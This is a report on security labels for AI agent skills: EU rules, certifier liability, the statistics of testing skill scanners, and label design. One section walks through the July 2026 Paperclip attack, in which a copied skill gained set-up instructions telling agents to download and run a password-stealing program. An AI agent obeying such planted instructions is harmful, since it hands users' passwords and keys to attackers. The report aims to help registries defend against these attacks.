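Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, reports that since 27 September 2026 the EU has barred companies from selling products with vague claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly", but that companies have no clear way to prove an environmental claim. The same reform bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they rest on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. No equivalent ban covers self-made security labels, so a company may invent a "verified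 secure" badge more freely than a "sustainable" one.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on products with digital elements, will extend CE marking to software security. Manufacturers already put the mark on toys and electrical goods to declare that the products meet EU requirements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties, including CE marking, begin on 11 December 2027. Software manufacturers will put the mark on the declaration of conformity or on the website that accompanies the product.

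A manufacturer that uses the mark will declare that it has assessed the product's security risks, released it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, given it secure default settings and set up a process for handling flaws. The manufacturer must also provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years.

For most products, the manufacturer makes this assessment itself. Certain categories face stricter procedures, which can include an outside assessor. Malware-detection software is in one of them, so a commercial skill scanner may face closer scrutiny than the skills it scans. The CE mark will not mean that a government has approved a component or that nobody can misuse it. A registry that described a CE-marked component as "certified safe" would be overstating what the manufacturer declared.

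### When a certifier may have to pay

A regulator brought the actions against ControlScan and TRUSTe. A person harmed by a labelled component may want compensation from the issuer, which is harder to get.

The classic American case is *Hanberry v. Hearst*, which a California appeals court decided in 1969. Zayda Hanberry bought shoes advertised with the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine. She said that she slipped on a vinyl floor because the shoes were dangerously slippery, and that Hearst had either not tested them or tested them carelessly. Hearst had told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good.

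The court allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation but did not decide whether Hearst was liable. Hearst had not made or sold the shoes, but it lent its reputation to them for its own profit and expected buyers to rely on the seal. The court rejected stricter forms of liability that would have made Hearst pay even if it had been careful. It also distinguished a fault in the general design from a fault in one pair, because Hearst had never claimed to examine every pair.

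A registry that displays "Pass" beside an exact version of a skill claims to have examined that item, so this last defence would be weaker for the registry. But Hanberry suffered a physical injury, while most malicious skills steal passwords, data or money. American courts are generally more reluctant to hold a careless speaker liable for purely financial losses, especially when the speaker addressed a large and unknown audience.

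The main European example involves breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, as EU rules required before PIP could put the CE mark on its implants. PIP secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that inspecting the implants or PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud.

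In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records, but had to act once there was evidence that the implants might not comply. The Court added that certification was meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a certifier at fault must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent and liable to other patients.

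PIP passed an assessment and then supplied something else, which a malicious publisher can do much more easily. If courts applied the same approach to a registry, the registry would be most exposed to liability when it left a label in place after receiving a credible report about the component. However, the implant rules applied only to medical devices, and no similar scheme assigns duties to the issuers of skill badges.

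### Free and open-source registries

The FTC Act can still cover a free registry, since a company may use a free product to attract customers or collect data. The Act applies less broadly to non-profit organisations. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could act against a non-profit association that brought substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members. The Act might cover a registry run by an industry foundation, but it probably would not cover a volunteer project with no commercial purpose.

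Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post on them, but not for what they write themselves. A registry is therefore better protected when it shows a publisher's own description than when it adds its own "Pass" verdict. It is less clear how the law would treat Vercel, which displays verdicts that outside security firms produce for its site.

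The Cyber Resilience Act exempts free and open-source software that its developers do not supply in the course of a commercial activity. According to the Act's preamble, hosting software in an open repository does not alone count as placing it on the market. Because the exemption depends on the activity as well as the licence, a company that charges for an open-source plugin or makes money from it in other ways may have the full duties of a manufacturer.

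The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they may not put the CE mark on the software they support. The Act also allows the European Commission to create voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, which could eventually give registries a recognised alternative to their own badges.

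The EU's new Product Liability Directive similarly exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Where it applies, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability for a defective product that injures someone or destroys their personal data.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so it is uncertain whether the Act covers a skill made up entirely of plain-English instructions, even if a company sells it. Most skills on ClawHub include no code files.

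## Which performance figures justify which words?

The FTC's cases against seal companies require an issuer to do the checks it describes, but don't set a figure for how well those checks must work. A word such as "scanned" needs little more than accurate records. A percentage needs a test with hundreds of recent attacks that the scanner's developers have not seen. "Safe" needs evidence of what a component can do when an agent uses it, which a scan of its files cannot provide.

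### Claims and the evidence they need

The table lists claims from weakest to strongest. It is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard, and the names and results in the last column are invented.

| Words on the label | Least evidence needed | Must not imply | A sentence that could be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher verified | The publisher proved control of a named account or domain on a recorded date | Anyone inspected the component | "The publisher of version 1.3 proved control of example.com on 3 December 2026." |
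| Scanned | A record of the scanner, its version, the files it read and the date, plus a test showing that it beats chance | The result was clean, or the scanner catches most attacks | "Scanner A 2.1 read all 14 files of version 1.3 on 3 December 2026." |
| No known malware found | A clean result from a scanner with current malware records, tested on malware already in circulation | The component contains no new malware or harmful instructions | "Scanner A found no known malware in version 1.3 on 3 December 2026." |
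| Reviewed | A qualified person read every file against written criteria and recorded a decision | The reviewer ran the component or has read later versions | "A reviewer at Registry B read every file in version 1.3 and found no breach of its published rules." |
| Detects at least X% of a named threat | An independent test in which the lower end of the 95% interval is at least X, published with the false alarm rate | A component that passed has an X% chance of being harmless | "In Laboratory C's November 2026 test, Scanner A caught all 300 password-stealing skills and wrongly flagged 12 of 1,000 harmless ones." |
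| Certified to a named standard | A public standard with testable requirements, and an independent assessor's finding that this version meets them | The component is harmless in ways the standard does not cover | "Laboratory C found that version 1.3 met every requirement of Standard D." |
| Safe for a stated use | Enforced limits on what the component can reach, and attack tests under those limits with a named agent and model | Safety with other permissions, agents or tasks | "In 300 attack tests, Sandbox E kept version 1.3 off the network and inside one folder." |

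"Publisher verified" comes first because an issuer can apply it without opening a file. The label still helps users avoid a fake copy of a popular skill. The verification date matters because accounts can change owners.

The label "scanned" means that a scan took place, so the main evidence for it is a record of the scan. Users can fairly assume from the label that the scanner performs better than chance, so the issuer also needs test results in which its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100 per cent.

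"No known malware found" and "reviewed" need different kinds of evidence. Yang, Zheng and colleagues propose that a security assessment is valid only if its evidence is enough to establish the property in question. They distinguish four sources of evidence: known patterns, the meaning of code and text, behaviour at run time, and many repeated attack attempts. Malware records supply known patterns, which can support "no known malware found" but no broader claim. Adding more antivirus engines does not support a broader claim either, because the engines, unlike a reviewer, do not interpret the meaning of a skill's instructions.

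"Reviewed" also suggests that a person did the reading, so if a language model did it, the label should name the model. Xiong and Zhang suggest that registries should show whether a status reflects a metadata check, an automated scan or human inspection. Human reviewers make mistakes too, as the mislabelled skills in the MalWild collection showed, so "reviewed" should describe what the reviewer did and not promise anything about the component.

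A detection rate describes the scanner, while every other claim in the table describes a component or its publisher. The probability that a component that passed is harmless depends on the base rate of harmful components as well as the detection rate, so users could easily misread "detects 99%" as meaning that such a component is 99 per cent certain to be harmless.

"Certified" is a stronger claim because it means an assessor has tested this component against public requirements. Its value depends on those requirements. A certificate that required only a licence file and a contact address would mean little more than "publisher verified".

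"Safe for a stated use" comes last because it predicts what will happen. It needs evidence of behaviour at run time, and enough attack attempts that a good result is unlikely to be luck.

### How many test cases does a percentage need?

A scanner that misses 1 attack in 100 will usually catch every attack in a test of 20, so a perfect score does not prove that a scanner never misses anything. The number of test cases determines how high the true miss rate could still be.

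1. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ.
2. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent.
3. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table gives exact figures, including the number of cases needed if the scanner misses one.

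| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Misses under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Most scanners miss more than one attack. If a scanner catches 95 of 100 attacks, the 95 per cent interval for its sensitivity runs from about 89 to 98 per cent. Its vendor can truthfully report the 95 out of 100, but the test supports a claim of only about "detects at least 89%", not "at least 95%". A scanner that scored 97 per cent would need to be tested on about 460 attacks to justify "at least 95%".

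These figures assume that each case is a separate attack. Koi traced 335 malicious skills on ClawHub to one campaign, so a test on 300 of those would be closer to a test on one case than on 300 separate ones.

A registry can also measure residual risk directly by having experts examine a random sample of the components that passed its scan. If the experts found nothing harmful in 3,000, the residual risk would be below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This method requires no estimate of the base rate or the scanner's sensitivity, but it relies on the experts to recognise harm. It is also a lot of work; by comparison, Xiong and Zhang's two reviewers judged 180 skills.

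### How sensitive must a check be?

A registry could instead start with the residual risk it is willing to accept and work out how good its scanner has to be. Rearranging Bayes' rule for a clean result gives:

**required sensitivity = 1 − specificity × (target odds of harm ÷ odds before the scan)**

Suppose 5 per cent of a registry's components are harmful, and its operators want no more than 0.1 per cent of those that pass the scan to be harmful. A pass then has to lower the odds that a component is harmful from 0.0526 to 0.0010, a factor of about 53. With a specificity of 95 per cent, the scanner needs a sensitivity of 1 − 0.95 ÷ 53, or about 98.2 per cent.

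| Harmful before the scan | Sensitivity needed to reach 0.1% | Test cases needed to show it, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.6% | 31 |
| 2% | 95.3% | 63 |
| 5% | 98.2% | 165 |
| 12% | 99.3% | 429 |

Snyk's count of malicious skills in early 2026 was close to the 2 per cent row, and Koi's first count matches the 12 per cent row. Skill-vetter's sensitivity of 93 per cent with the model Qwen3.6 would be good enough only for the first row. No one can tell which row applies to a registry without knowing its base rate to within a factor of six, and ClawHub's users did not know it that precisely in early 2026.

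Specificity hardly affects the required sensitivity. In the 5 per cent row, raising specificity from 95 to 100 per cent lowers the required sensitivity only from 98.2 to 98.1 per cent. False alarms still matter to registries because they waste reviewers' time and block honest publishers.

### What the test cases must be like

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases the tester drew from a particular collection, not for whether that collection resembles the attacks users face. AI-Infra-Guard scored 93 per cent on SkillTrustBench with the model DeepSeek-V4 (interval roughly 88 to 96 per cent), but under 10 per cent on MalWild. Thousands more SkillTrustBench cases would have narrowed the interval without revealing the low score on MalWild.

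Test cases need to be recent because attackers change their methods and developers add old attacks to their scanners' records. AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026) shows how much work this takes. The antivirus-testing laboratory evaluates tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year, discards many because they are duplicates, not clearly malicious or no longer online, and uses 100 live cases a month.

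Someone other than the vendor should choose the test cases. Tencent helped build SkillTrustBench, on which its own scanner has the top score. That isn't evidence of cheating, but a company's idea of a malicious skill will probably shape both its scanner and its test. Outside collections also have biases, so a tester should draw on several. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a June draft from an association of security vendors and testing laboratories, advises testers to disclose where their cases came from and to avoid giving any one vendor's cases too much weight.

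The cases must also be new to the developers. According to Yang, Zheng and colleagues, Tencent automatically collects AI-Infra-Guard's false alarms and misses and uses them to update its prompts and rules. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but those cases can no longer measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 procedures*, the rules for a long-running antivirus test, address this problem. If fixing a technical fault means showing the vendor some of the samples, Virus Bulletin may postpone the test until it has a set the vendor has not seen.

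Some test cases should come from people trying to get past the scanner. Collections of past attacks mostly represent attackers who didn't need to defeat this particular scanner, and confidence intervals don't account for an attacker who has studied it and chosen a method it misses. A tester could give skilled people access to the scanner and a fixed number of attempts, then report how many harmful components passed. The report should keep this result separate from the average detection rate, because it depends on the attackers' skill and effort.

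An average detection rate can hide a scanner's failure on one kind of attack. Suppose that 285 of 300 test skills contain malicious code and the other 15 contain only harmful instructions. A scanner that catches all the code and none of the instructions scores 95%, yet an attacker can get past it by writing instructions in plain English. The AMTSO draft therefore calls for separate results and case counts for each category of attack. Tests must then be much larger to support equally strong claims about every category. If a tester divides 300 cases equally among ten categories, a perfect score supports "misses under 1%" overall but only "misses under 10%" in any one category.

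The tester also has to confirm that each attack works. Under the AMTSO draft, a case normally counts as a missed detection only if the harm can occur with the security product switched off. Otherwise a scanner could lose marks for passing a skill that does no harm. Where possible, testers should check this before and after the test, since an update to the agent's language model can stop an attack from working. If the model refuses a harmful instruction by itself, the security product gets no credit for the refusal.

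AI-based scanners can also give different verdicts on the same files. The AMTSO draft recommends repeated runs when this affects the result, and reporting the spread of outcomes and the margin of error. If a scanner catches a case in two runs out of three, how to count it depends on the registry. If publishers can resubmit a rejected skill as often as they like, it makes sense to count the case as a miss, since an attacker would try again.

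The draft also recommends measuring false alarms by testing with legitimate work that looks risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data or a developer's search for exposed passwords, and reporting the results separately from the detection rate. AMTSO has since adopted the guidelines and published them on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page.

Vendors and testers wrote the draft. Three contributors work for Gen, whose scanner labels skills on skills.sh, and others work for the testing laboratories AV-TEST and AVLab. The contributors know the subject well, but vendors have an interest in how strict the tests are.

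### What do antivirus marks require?

Antivirus laboratories have already had to choose thresholds, and their choices differ widely. AV-TEST's *Certified Security* page, Virus Bulletin's procedures and AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) explain three of the laboratories' marks. J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up when it matters* gives the criteria for AV-Comparatives' business award. AMTSO's standard covers tests rather than products.

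| Mark | Detection required | What else counts |
|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST seal for Windows products | No separate figure; 10 of 18 points overall | Protection, speed and usability carry six points each, and false alarms reduce the usability score |
| Virus Bulletin's VB100 | 75% for grade D, the lowest pass; 99.5% for A+ | The product must not raise too many false alarms |
| AV-Comparatives' business award | 90% in each of two tests | No false alarms on business software in the malware test |
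| AVLab certification | 99.6%, up from 99% before January 2026 | The laboratory also measures how long the product takes to remove a threat |
| AMTSO compliance | None | The tester notifies vendors, follows a test plan and takes feedback |

A buyer therefore learns very little from the word "certified" alone. A product can pass VB100 while missing a quarter of the samples, although its grade shows this. At AV-TEST, good scores for speed and usability can make up for a weak protection score. AV-TEST's "TOP PRODUCT" label is much harder to get because it requires 17.5 out of 18 points.

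The percentages are not comparable either, because each laboratory uses its own attacks. VB100 tests how well a product recognises common malicious files before they run. AVLab uses malware delivered from the internet, and warns that results may differ for malware that arrives by email or on a portable drive. A skill scanner's mark would need to state similar limits. For example, a good result on skills would not show how well the scanner works on MCP servers.

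A product that blocks all 200 attacks in a two-month round of AV-Comparatives' consumer test has a miss rate of no more than about 1.5 per cent, by the rule of three, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. AV-Comparatives itself warns that 100 per cent does not mean a product "will always protect against all threats on the web". It also starts with slightly more cases than it needs and drops some that every product detected, beginning with the oldest. This makes it easier to tell products apart but leaves a harder set of cases, so the score does not estimate how often a product blocks attacks in general.

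AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* groups products with close scores into clusters and treats all products in a cluster as equally effective, provided that their false alarm rates are below the industry average. A registry that ranked scanners by tenths of a percentage point would claim more than its data could support.

The methodology also requires testers to choose "Allow" whenever a product asks the user what to do about a malicious program. If the program then harms the computer, the result counts as "user-dependent", not as blocked. ClawHub's "suspicious" verdict adds a warning but leaves the skill available, so a test of ClawHub's protection should count skills with that verdict separately from blocked skills.

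An award with high thresholds is not always selective. Fifteen of the 16 products in AV-Comparatives' July 2026 business test won the award. In the consumer test, seven of 20 products reached the top level, and AV-Comparatives adjusted the awards of products with many false alarms (*Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, 2026). An award that almost every product wins can still be useful if it keeps out bad products, but it gives buyers little help in choosing among the winners.

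The rules for running a test matter as much as the threshold. A vendor normally cannot withdraw once Virus Bulletin has started collecting data, and Virus Bulletin publishes the report whether the product passes or fails. Otherwise, a vendor could take many tests and advertise the best result. Vendors get at least a week to dispute the results, but Virus Bulletin makes the final decision.

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti Malware Solutions* (2019) governs what testers and vendors tell each other. AMTSO posts notices of planned tests and later posts vendors' comments and whether each test complied. It does not endorse particular tests. "AMTSO compliant" therefore describes how a laboratory conducted its test, and a product can do badly in a fully compliant test.

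None of these marks covers skill scanners, but testing of AI security products has begun. AMTSO's page for the *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists a test of gateways and firewalls that started in April 2026, with a publication date in July.

### How few false alarms do registries need?

Antivirus laboratories accept some false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) notes that no product is immune from them. People who run software repositories tolerate far fewer. *Bad Snakes* studied malware scanning on the Python Package Index, the main public repository for Python software. The administrators interviewed for the study considered even a 0.01 per cent false positive rate too high, because the repository receives so many releases.

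On a registry with 65,000 harmless components, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent means six or seven false alarms each time the scanner checks the whole catalogue. ClawHub's static analysis wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the harmless skills in Xiong and Zhang's pool, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms on a registry of that size. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whether a skill needed attention, not whether it was malware. Still, the gap is very large and helps to explain why registries let "suspicious" components stay online.

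Few tests could confirm such a low rate. By the rule of three, a scanner would have to clear about 30,000 harmless components without a false alarm to show that its rate was below 0.01 per cent. The false alarm test in AV-Comparatives' consumer series uses about 1,000 popular web domains and 100 applications. A product that raises no false alarms in that test has shown a rate below about 0.3 per cent for popular domains and 3 per cent for applications.

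The administrators' standard makes most sense for a scanner that blocks releases automatically or sends every alert to a volunteer. A scanner that only decides which components a reviewer reads first can raise many more false alarms, if reviewers have time to deal with them. The required specificity therefore depends on what happens after the scanner flags a component, and an issuer should decide that before choosing a scanner.

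### Should users see the result of a weak scan?

Registries have good reasons to publish even a weak scan. It is often the only outside assessment a user sees, and publishing the results lets outside researchers check the scanner and lets publishers dispute mistakes. Xiong and Zhang want registries to show each scanner's scope, version and uncertain results instead of combining them into one authoritative badge.

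The argument against a "Pass" badge is that users will read much more into it than the scan supports. Given VirusTotal's results in Xiong and Zhang's pool, an 8 per cent rise in installations would cancel the scan's benefit. Publishing the scanner's sensitivity beside the badge would be more honest, but few users are likely to work out what that figure means for the skill they are considering.

Both arguments have force because they concern different results. A scanner with low sensitivity can still give useful warnings if it rarely flags harmless components. For a flagged component, Bayes' rule takes this form:

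**odds of harm after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)**

In Xiong and Zhang's pool, a flag from ClawHub's static analysis multiplied the odds that a skill deserved attention by about 4.7, while a clean result multiplied them by only 0.82. A flag from VirusTotal multiplied the odds by 1.6. Static analysis results are therefore worth showing mainly when they flag something.

This favours using a weak scanner internally to block clear threats and choose what reviewers read first, and showing a public warning when a flag is reasonably reliable. The full results can still go in a data file for researchers and publishers. But people may assume that anything without a warning has been cleared, so a registry would have to test how its users respond before concluding that showing only warnings was better.

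The threshold for a visible "Pass" is a matter of judgement, but one defensible minimum is that a clean result should reduce the odds of harm at least tenfold. At 95 per cent specificity, this requires 90.5 per cent sensitivity, close to the 90 per cent that AV-Comparatives requires for its business award. Skill-vetter met this minimum in Yang, Ying and colleagues' tests, though most of the attacks were constructed for testing. None of the three ClawHub scanners in Xiong and Zhang's study came near it when judged by the reviewers' broader standard.

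### Can "safe" ever be justified?

The case against "safe" is that an issuer cannot know how a component will behave in every agent, with every task and set of permissions. Attackers also adapt. Yang, Zheng and colleagues' principle supports the same conclusion, because reading files, however many, cannot establish what an agent will do at run time. AV-Comparatives will not infer general protection from a score of 100 per cent, and a registry has even less reason to infer safety from one clean scan.

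However, people often use "safe" in a limited sense. A lift marked safe for eight passengers may not be safe for twenty. An issuer could make a similar claim about a component if something outside the component enforced the limit. For instance, a sandbox might let an image-resizing skill read one folder and write to another, but block access to the network and passwords. Whatever instructions its author wrote, the skill could not send the user's files to a stranger unless the sandbox failed.

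The evidence for this claim would come from tests of the sandbox, including attempts to break out of it, and the rule of three would apply to those attempts. The claim would have to be limited to named harms, because a skill confined to a folder could still ruin the images there, and a skill that only gives advice could give dangerous advice. The claim would also lapse if the user gave the skill wider access.

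The label "safe for a stated use" can therefore be justified for some components with narrow tasks. It is much harder to justify for a skill that reads email and sends replies, because an attacker would want the same access the skill needs to do its job.

"Safe" may be the wrong label even when the evidence supports it. Most people misunderstood the browser padlock, and many would probably remember "safe" and forget the conditions. The label "Cannot use the network or open files outside this folder" would give users the same assurance, and they can tell when it stops applying.

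## What should a label show, and how is it kept true?

A useful label shows which version the issuer checked, when and how, and what access the component requests. It should lapse when the evidence behind it no longer applies. By the end of 2026, OpenClaw and NVIDIA had adopted several technical measures for this, including file hashes and digital signatures. Neither had documented random audits of labelled components or compensation for users harmed by them.

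### Rewriting a ClawHub result

ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) is a result page for version 0.2.4 of a skill that collects ClawHub's published security results for the other skills on a user's computer. It lists a verdict of "benign" with "high" confidence, the model gpt-5-mini and the date 3 March 2026.

On that date, a language model read the skill's files and judged its code, instructions and requested access consistent with its stated purpose. A reader would probably conclude from the label that someone had found the skill safe and was nearly certain of it, which is more than this evidence supports. "High" is ClawScan's rating of its own verdict, not a measured accuracy. The rating also does little to distinguish this skill, because ClawScan gave the same one to 87 per cent of the skills that Koc and colleagues collected.

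The page has useful details further down. ClawHub explains that the skill needs the user's VirusTotal key and an automated web browser, and advises users to read the bundled script before running it. But the page has no miss rate, file hash or expiry date, and a user who stops at "benign" misses the advice. A short label for the same skill could read:

> On 3 March 2026 an AI model read the files in version 0.2.4 of this skill and found that they match its description. ClawHub did not run the skill. The skill needs your VirusTotal key and internet access. This result expires on 2 April 2026.

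The label itself should show the most important facts, since few shoppers in the thermostat study opened the details behind a QR code. A details page could hold the rest.

| Item | Entry for this skill |
|---|---|
| Exact version | 0.2.4, with a SHA-256 hash of all its files |
| Scanner | ClawScan, with its version number, using the model gpt-5-mini |
| Examined | Instructions, bundled script and declared requirements |
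| Not examined | Behaviour when the skill runs, the browser it needs, the web pages it opens, later versions |
| Miss rate | Not measured for this model. In a 2026 test, an AI-based scanner on ClawHub missed 39% of skills that needed review (95% interval 30–47%) |
| Access requested | The VirusTotal key, which it may read from an OpenClaw settings file; the main files of installed skills; the ClawHub and VirusTotal websites; a place to save its report |
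| Expiry | 2 April 2026, or as soon as any file changes |

ClawHub would have to supply the hash and ClawScan's version number. The miss rate comes from Xiong and Zhang's comparison with human reviewers. The 30-day expiry is a judgement, because a shorter period requires more scans and a longer one leaves old results on display.

skills.sh (2026) shows "Pass" and "Risk Level: SAFE" for a component that Gen analysed on 17 February. The label gives no version or expiry date. A user who finds it in December cannot tell whether Gen examined the current files.

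### Why a true label becomes false

The most obvious reason a label stops being true is that the publisher releases an update. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the histories of 3,159 skills in 856 online repositories. It found that publishers who revised a skill did so often, and that most revisions altered a rule or procedure for the agent to follow. But *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that publishers had not updated most of ClawHub's software-engineering skills since the first release. In June, 41 per cent of all ClawHub listings had more than one version, according to Xiong and Zhang. Making labels expire with each new version would therefore create no extra work for most skills.

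A component's behaviour can also change while its files stay the same. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) used package registries, repositories and changelogs to collect 107 real cases in which something a skill might depend on had changed. Such changes include a new web address, a new version of an outside package or a different way of logging in. Most are ordinary maintenance, but *SoK* (2026) points out that an attacker could alter a skill's surroundings instead of the skill itself.

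*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same test requests to 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools on these servers gave different responses even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. The sample is small and a different response isn't necessarily harmful, but a label tied only to a version number would have missed all seven changes.

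Some audits warn about outside content. In April, skills.sh (2026) showed a medium-risk warning from Snyk for a skill whose project downloads and runs an outside package. The package was a tool from Vercel, which owns skills.sh, but even a reputable dependency can change after the audit.

Scanners also go out of date. In March, gpt-5-mini reviewed the example skill, but by 31 May the newer GPT-5.5 had produced 99.6 per cent of the verdicts in Koc and colleagues' collection. Developers sometimes discover that a scanner had a blind spot all along. OpenClaw reports that version 0.2.1 of Tencent's A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent releases a fix. Earlier clean results from that version are no evidence about such files, although ClawScan looks for them separately.

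Finally, the publisher's account can change hands. Many marketplaces link to a skill on GitHub instead of keeping their own copy. If the owner abandons or renames the GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and put different files at the same address. A "publisher verified" label would then appear on files from someone the marketplace never verified. Holzbauer and colleagues identified marketplaces whose design allows this kind of takeover.

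### How the Paperclip skills turned malicious

An attack on skills.sh in July 2026 shows how quickly a label can become false. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives this account:

1. On 2 July, the attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name.
2. On 5 July, skills.sh recorded the first installations of the copied skills, which were still identical to the genuine ones.
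3. On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding project but left the skills' own files alone.
4. On 11 July, the attacker added set-up instructions that told agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. One of the skills was eighth on the site's trending list that day.
5. On 2 August, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

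By then, skills.sh had counted more than 1.7 million installations across the family of related skills. The number of people affected is unknown because the counter does not measure unique users and the total combines several skills.

Zenity (2026) publicised its research on 6 August as it launched its own service for analysing skills, so it had a commercial interest in the story. The removals and archived copies of the trending list support its main points. Zenity does not report which audit results skills.sh displayed for these skills, so the case does not show that a scanner failed. But even a perfect review on 5 July would have been out of date by 11 July.

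### Which remedies have registries adopted?

The table summarises what OpenClaw, Vercel and NVIDIA describe in their public documentation.

| Measure | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| File hashes | In use on ClawHub |
| Daily re-scans | OpenClaw announced them in February; its current audit page gives no schedule |
| Signatures | NVIDIA signs its own skills; for ClawHub, signing was still a proposal in mid-2026 |
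| Skill cards | In use at NVIDIA and on ClawHub |
| "Unknown" as a visible result | In use on ClawHub |
| Visible withdrawal | In use on ClawHub; skills.sh hides flagged skills from search and warns visitors |
| Notice to existing users | OpenClaw's software can look up current verdicts; no automatic alert documented |
| Random audits of labelled components | None documented |
| Published error rates | OpenClaw publishes benchmark results, but not beside its labels |
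| Appeals | In use on ClawHub |
| Compensation | None documented |

### Tying a label to what the issuer checked

A file hash ties a label to one exact set of files. The registry stores the hash with the review, and the installer recalculates it from the downloaded files. If the two hashes differ, the label does not apply. Hashing takes very little compute, but even correcting a typo changes the hash, so the registry has to repeat its check. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a strict version of this rule, in which even an approved edit by the agent itself would require a new check before the next session.

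A label tied to the hash of a Paperclip skill's folder would have lapsed when the attacker added the set-up instructions on 11 July. But the hash would not have covered the malicious code in the surrounding project, or any later change to the program that the instructions downloaded.

Hashes don't help with an MCP server on someone else's computer, because the user cannot see its files. Chen and colleagues propose comparing its behaviour instead. Their system records a tool's responses to a set of test requests when the registry admits it, then repeats a random selection of them before use. In an experiment with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks spoiled by a swapped tool from 15 of 16 to nine. The system requires extra calls to the tool and cannot detect a tool that gives the right answers while secretly copying data.

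Re-scanning can catch changes to a component and lets an improved scanner check old files again. If the scanner recognises an attack, daily scans limit exposure to about a day, whereas the malicious Paperclip skills stayed online for 22 days. The same attacker uploaded two packages to the Python Package Index. According to Zenity Labs, outside researchers identified one within two hours and the other within one hour.

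Repeated scans also produce more false alarms. Suppose an AI-based scanner wrongly flags a harmless skill 1 per cent of the time, and each run is independent. After 30 daily scans, it would have flagged 26 per cent of harmless skills at least once. The figure would be lower in practice because real runs are not fully independent. Even so, a registry should confirm a new flag before withdrawing a label. It could also save money by re-scanning only when the files, the outside content or the scanner has changed.

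A registry that promises regular scans needs to show when it falls behind. On 31 May, Koc and colleagues found 233 ClawHub skills with an out-of-date VirusTotal result and 1,580 with no result.

### Signatures and skill cards

Unlike a hash, a digital signature also shows who approved the files. The issuer signs them with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public certificate can check the signature. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells users to download NVIDIA's certificate, install a checking program and run it on the skill's folder. Few people are likely to do this for every skill, and the agents in Shan's tests never verified a signature, so the installer should check signatures automatically.

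The verification settings also matter. The commands in NVIDIA's launch announcement ignore unsigned files, so an attacker could add a new file without altering the signed ones and still pass the check. For production use, the verification guide recommends the strict setting, which does not allow unsigned additions.

Signing also requires the issuer to protect a key, because a thief could use it to sign malicious files. A signature alone is not evidence that the files are harmless, so NVIDIA signs a skill only after scanning and review.

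NVIDIA's skill cards record information that a signature cannot. For example, a developer could check the card for the company's route-planning skill to see who wrote it, what it accesses and whether anyone has tested the underlying software on real routes. NVIDIA has also released a tool that automatically fills in a card's required fields for a person to verify.

This makes cards easy to produce, but a card can be wrong, as app privacy labels and the declarations in Unit 42's study often were. A registry should therefore generate the list of requested access from the files where it can, and mark anything that comes only from the publisher.

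### Unknown results, withdrawals and notice

A label should distinguish an unfinished check from a pass. ClawHub has separate "Pending" and "Error" labels for this reason. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the manual for its command-line installer, when a user installs a skill from skills.sh through ClawHub, the installer marks it "Not scanned by ClawHub" and keeps that status after updates. Xiong and Zhang would go further by sending skills with missing or unreadable files to a separate queue and telling users why the result is unknown. This mainly disadvantages honest new publishers, whose skills may look suspicious while they wait.

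When a registry combines several scan results into one decision, it can hide the fact that some are missing. OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, a June 2026 guide for programmers, includes a sample response in which a skill has the decision "pass", although only static analysis has a result and the entries for VirusTotal and SkillSpector are empty. The sample is only an illustration, but software that read only the decision would treat one clean result the same as three.

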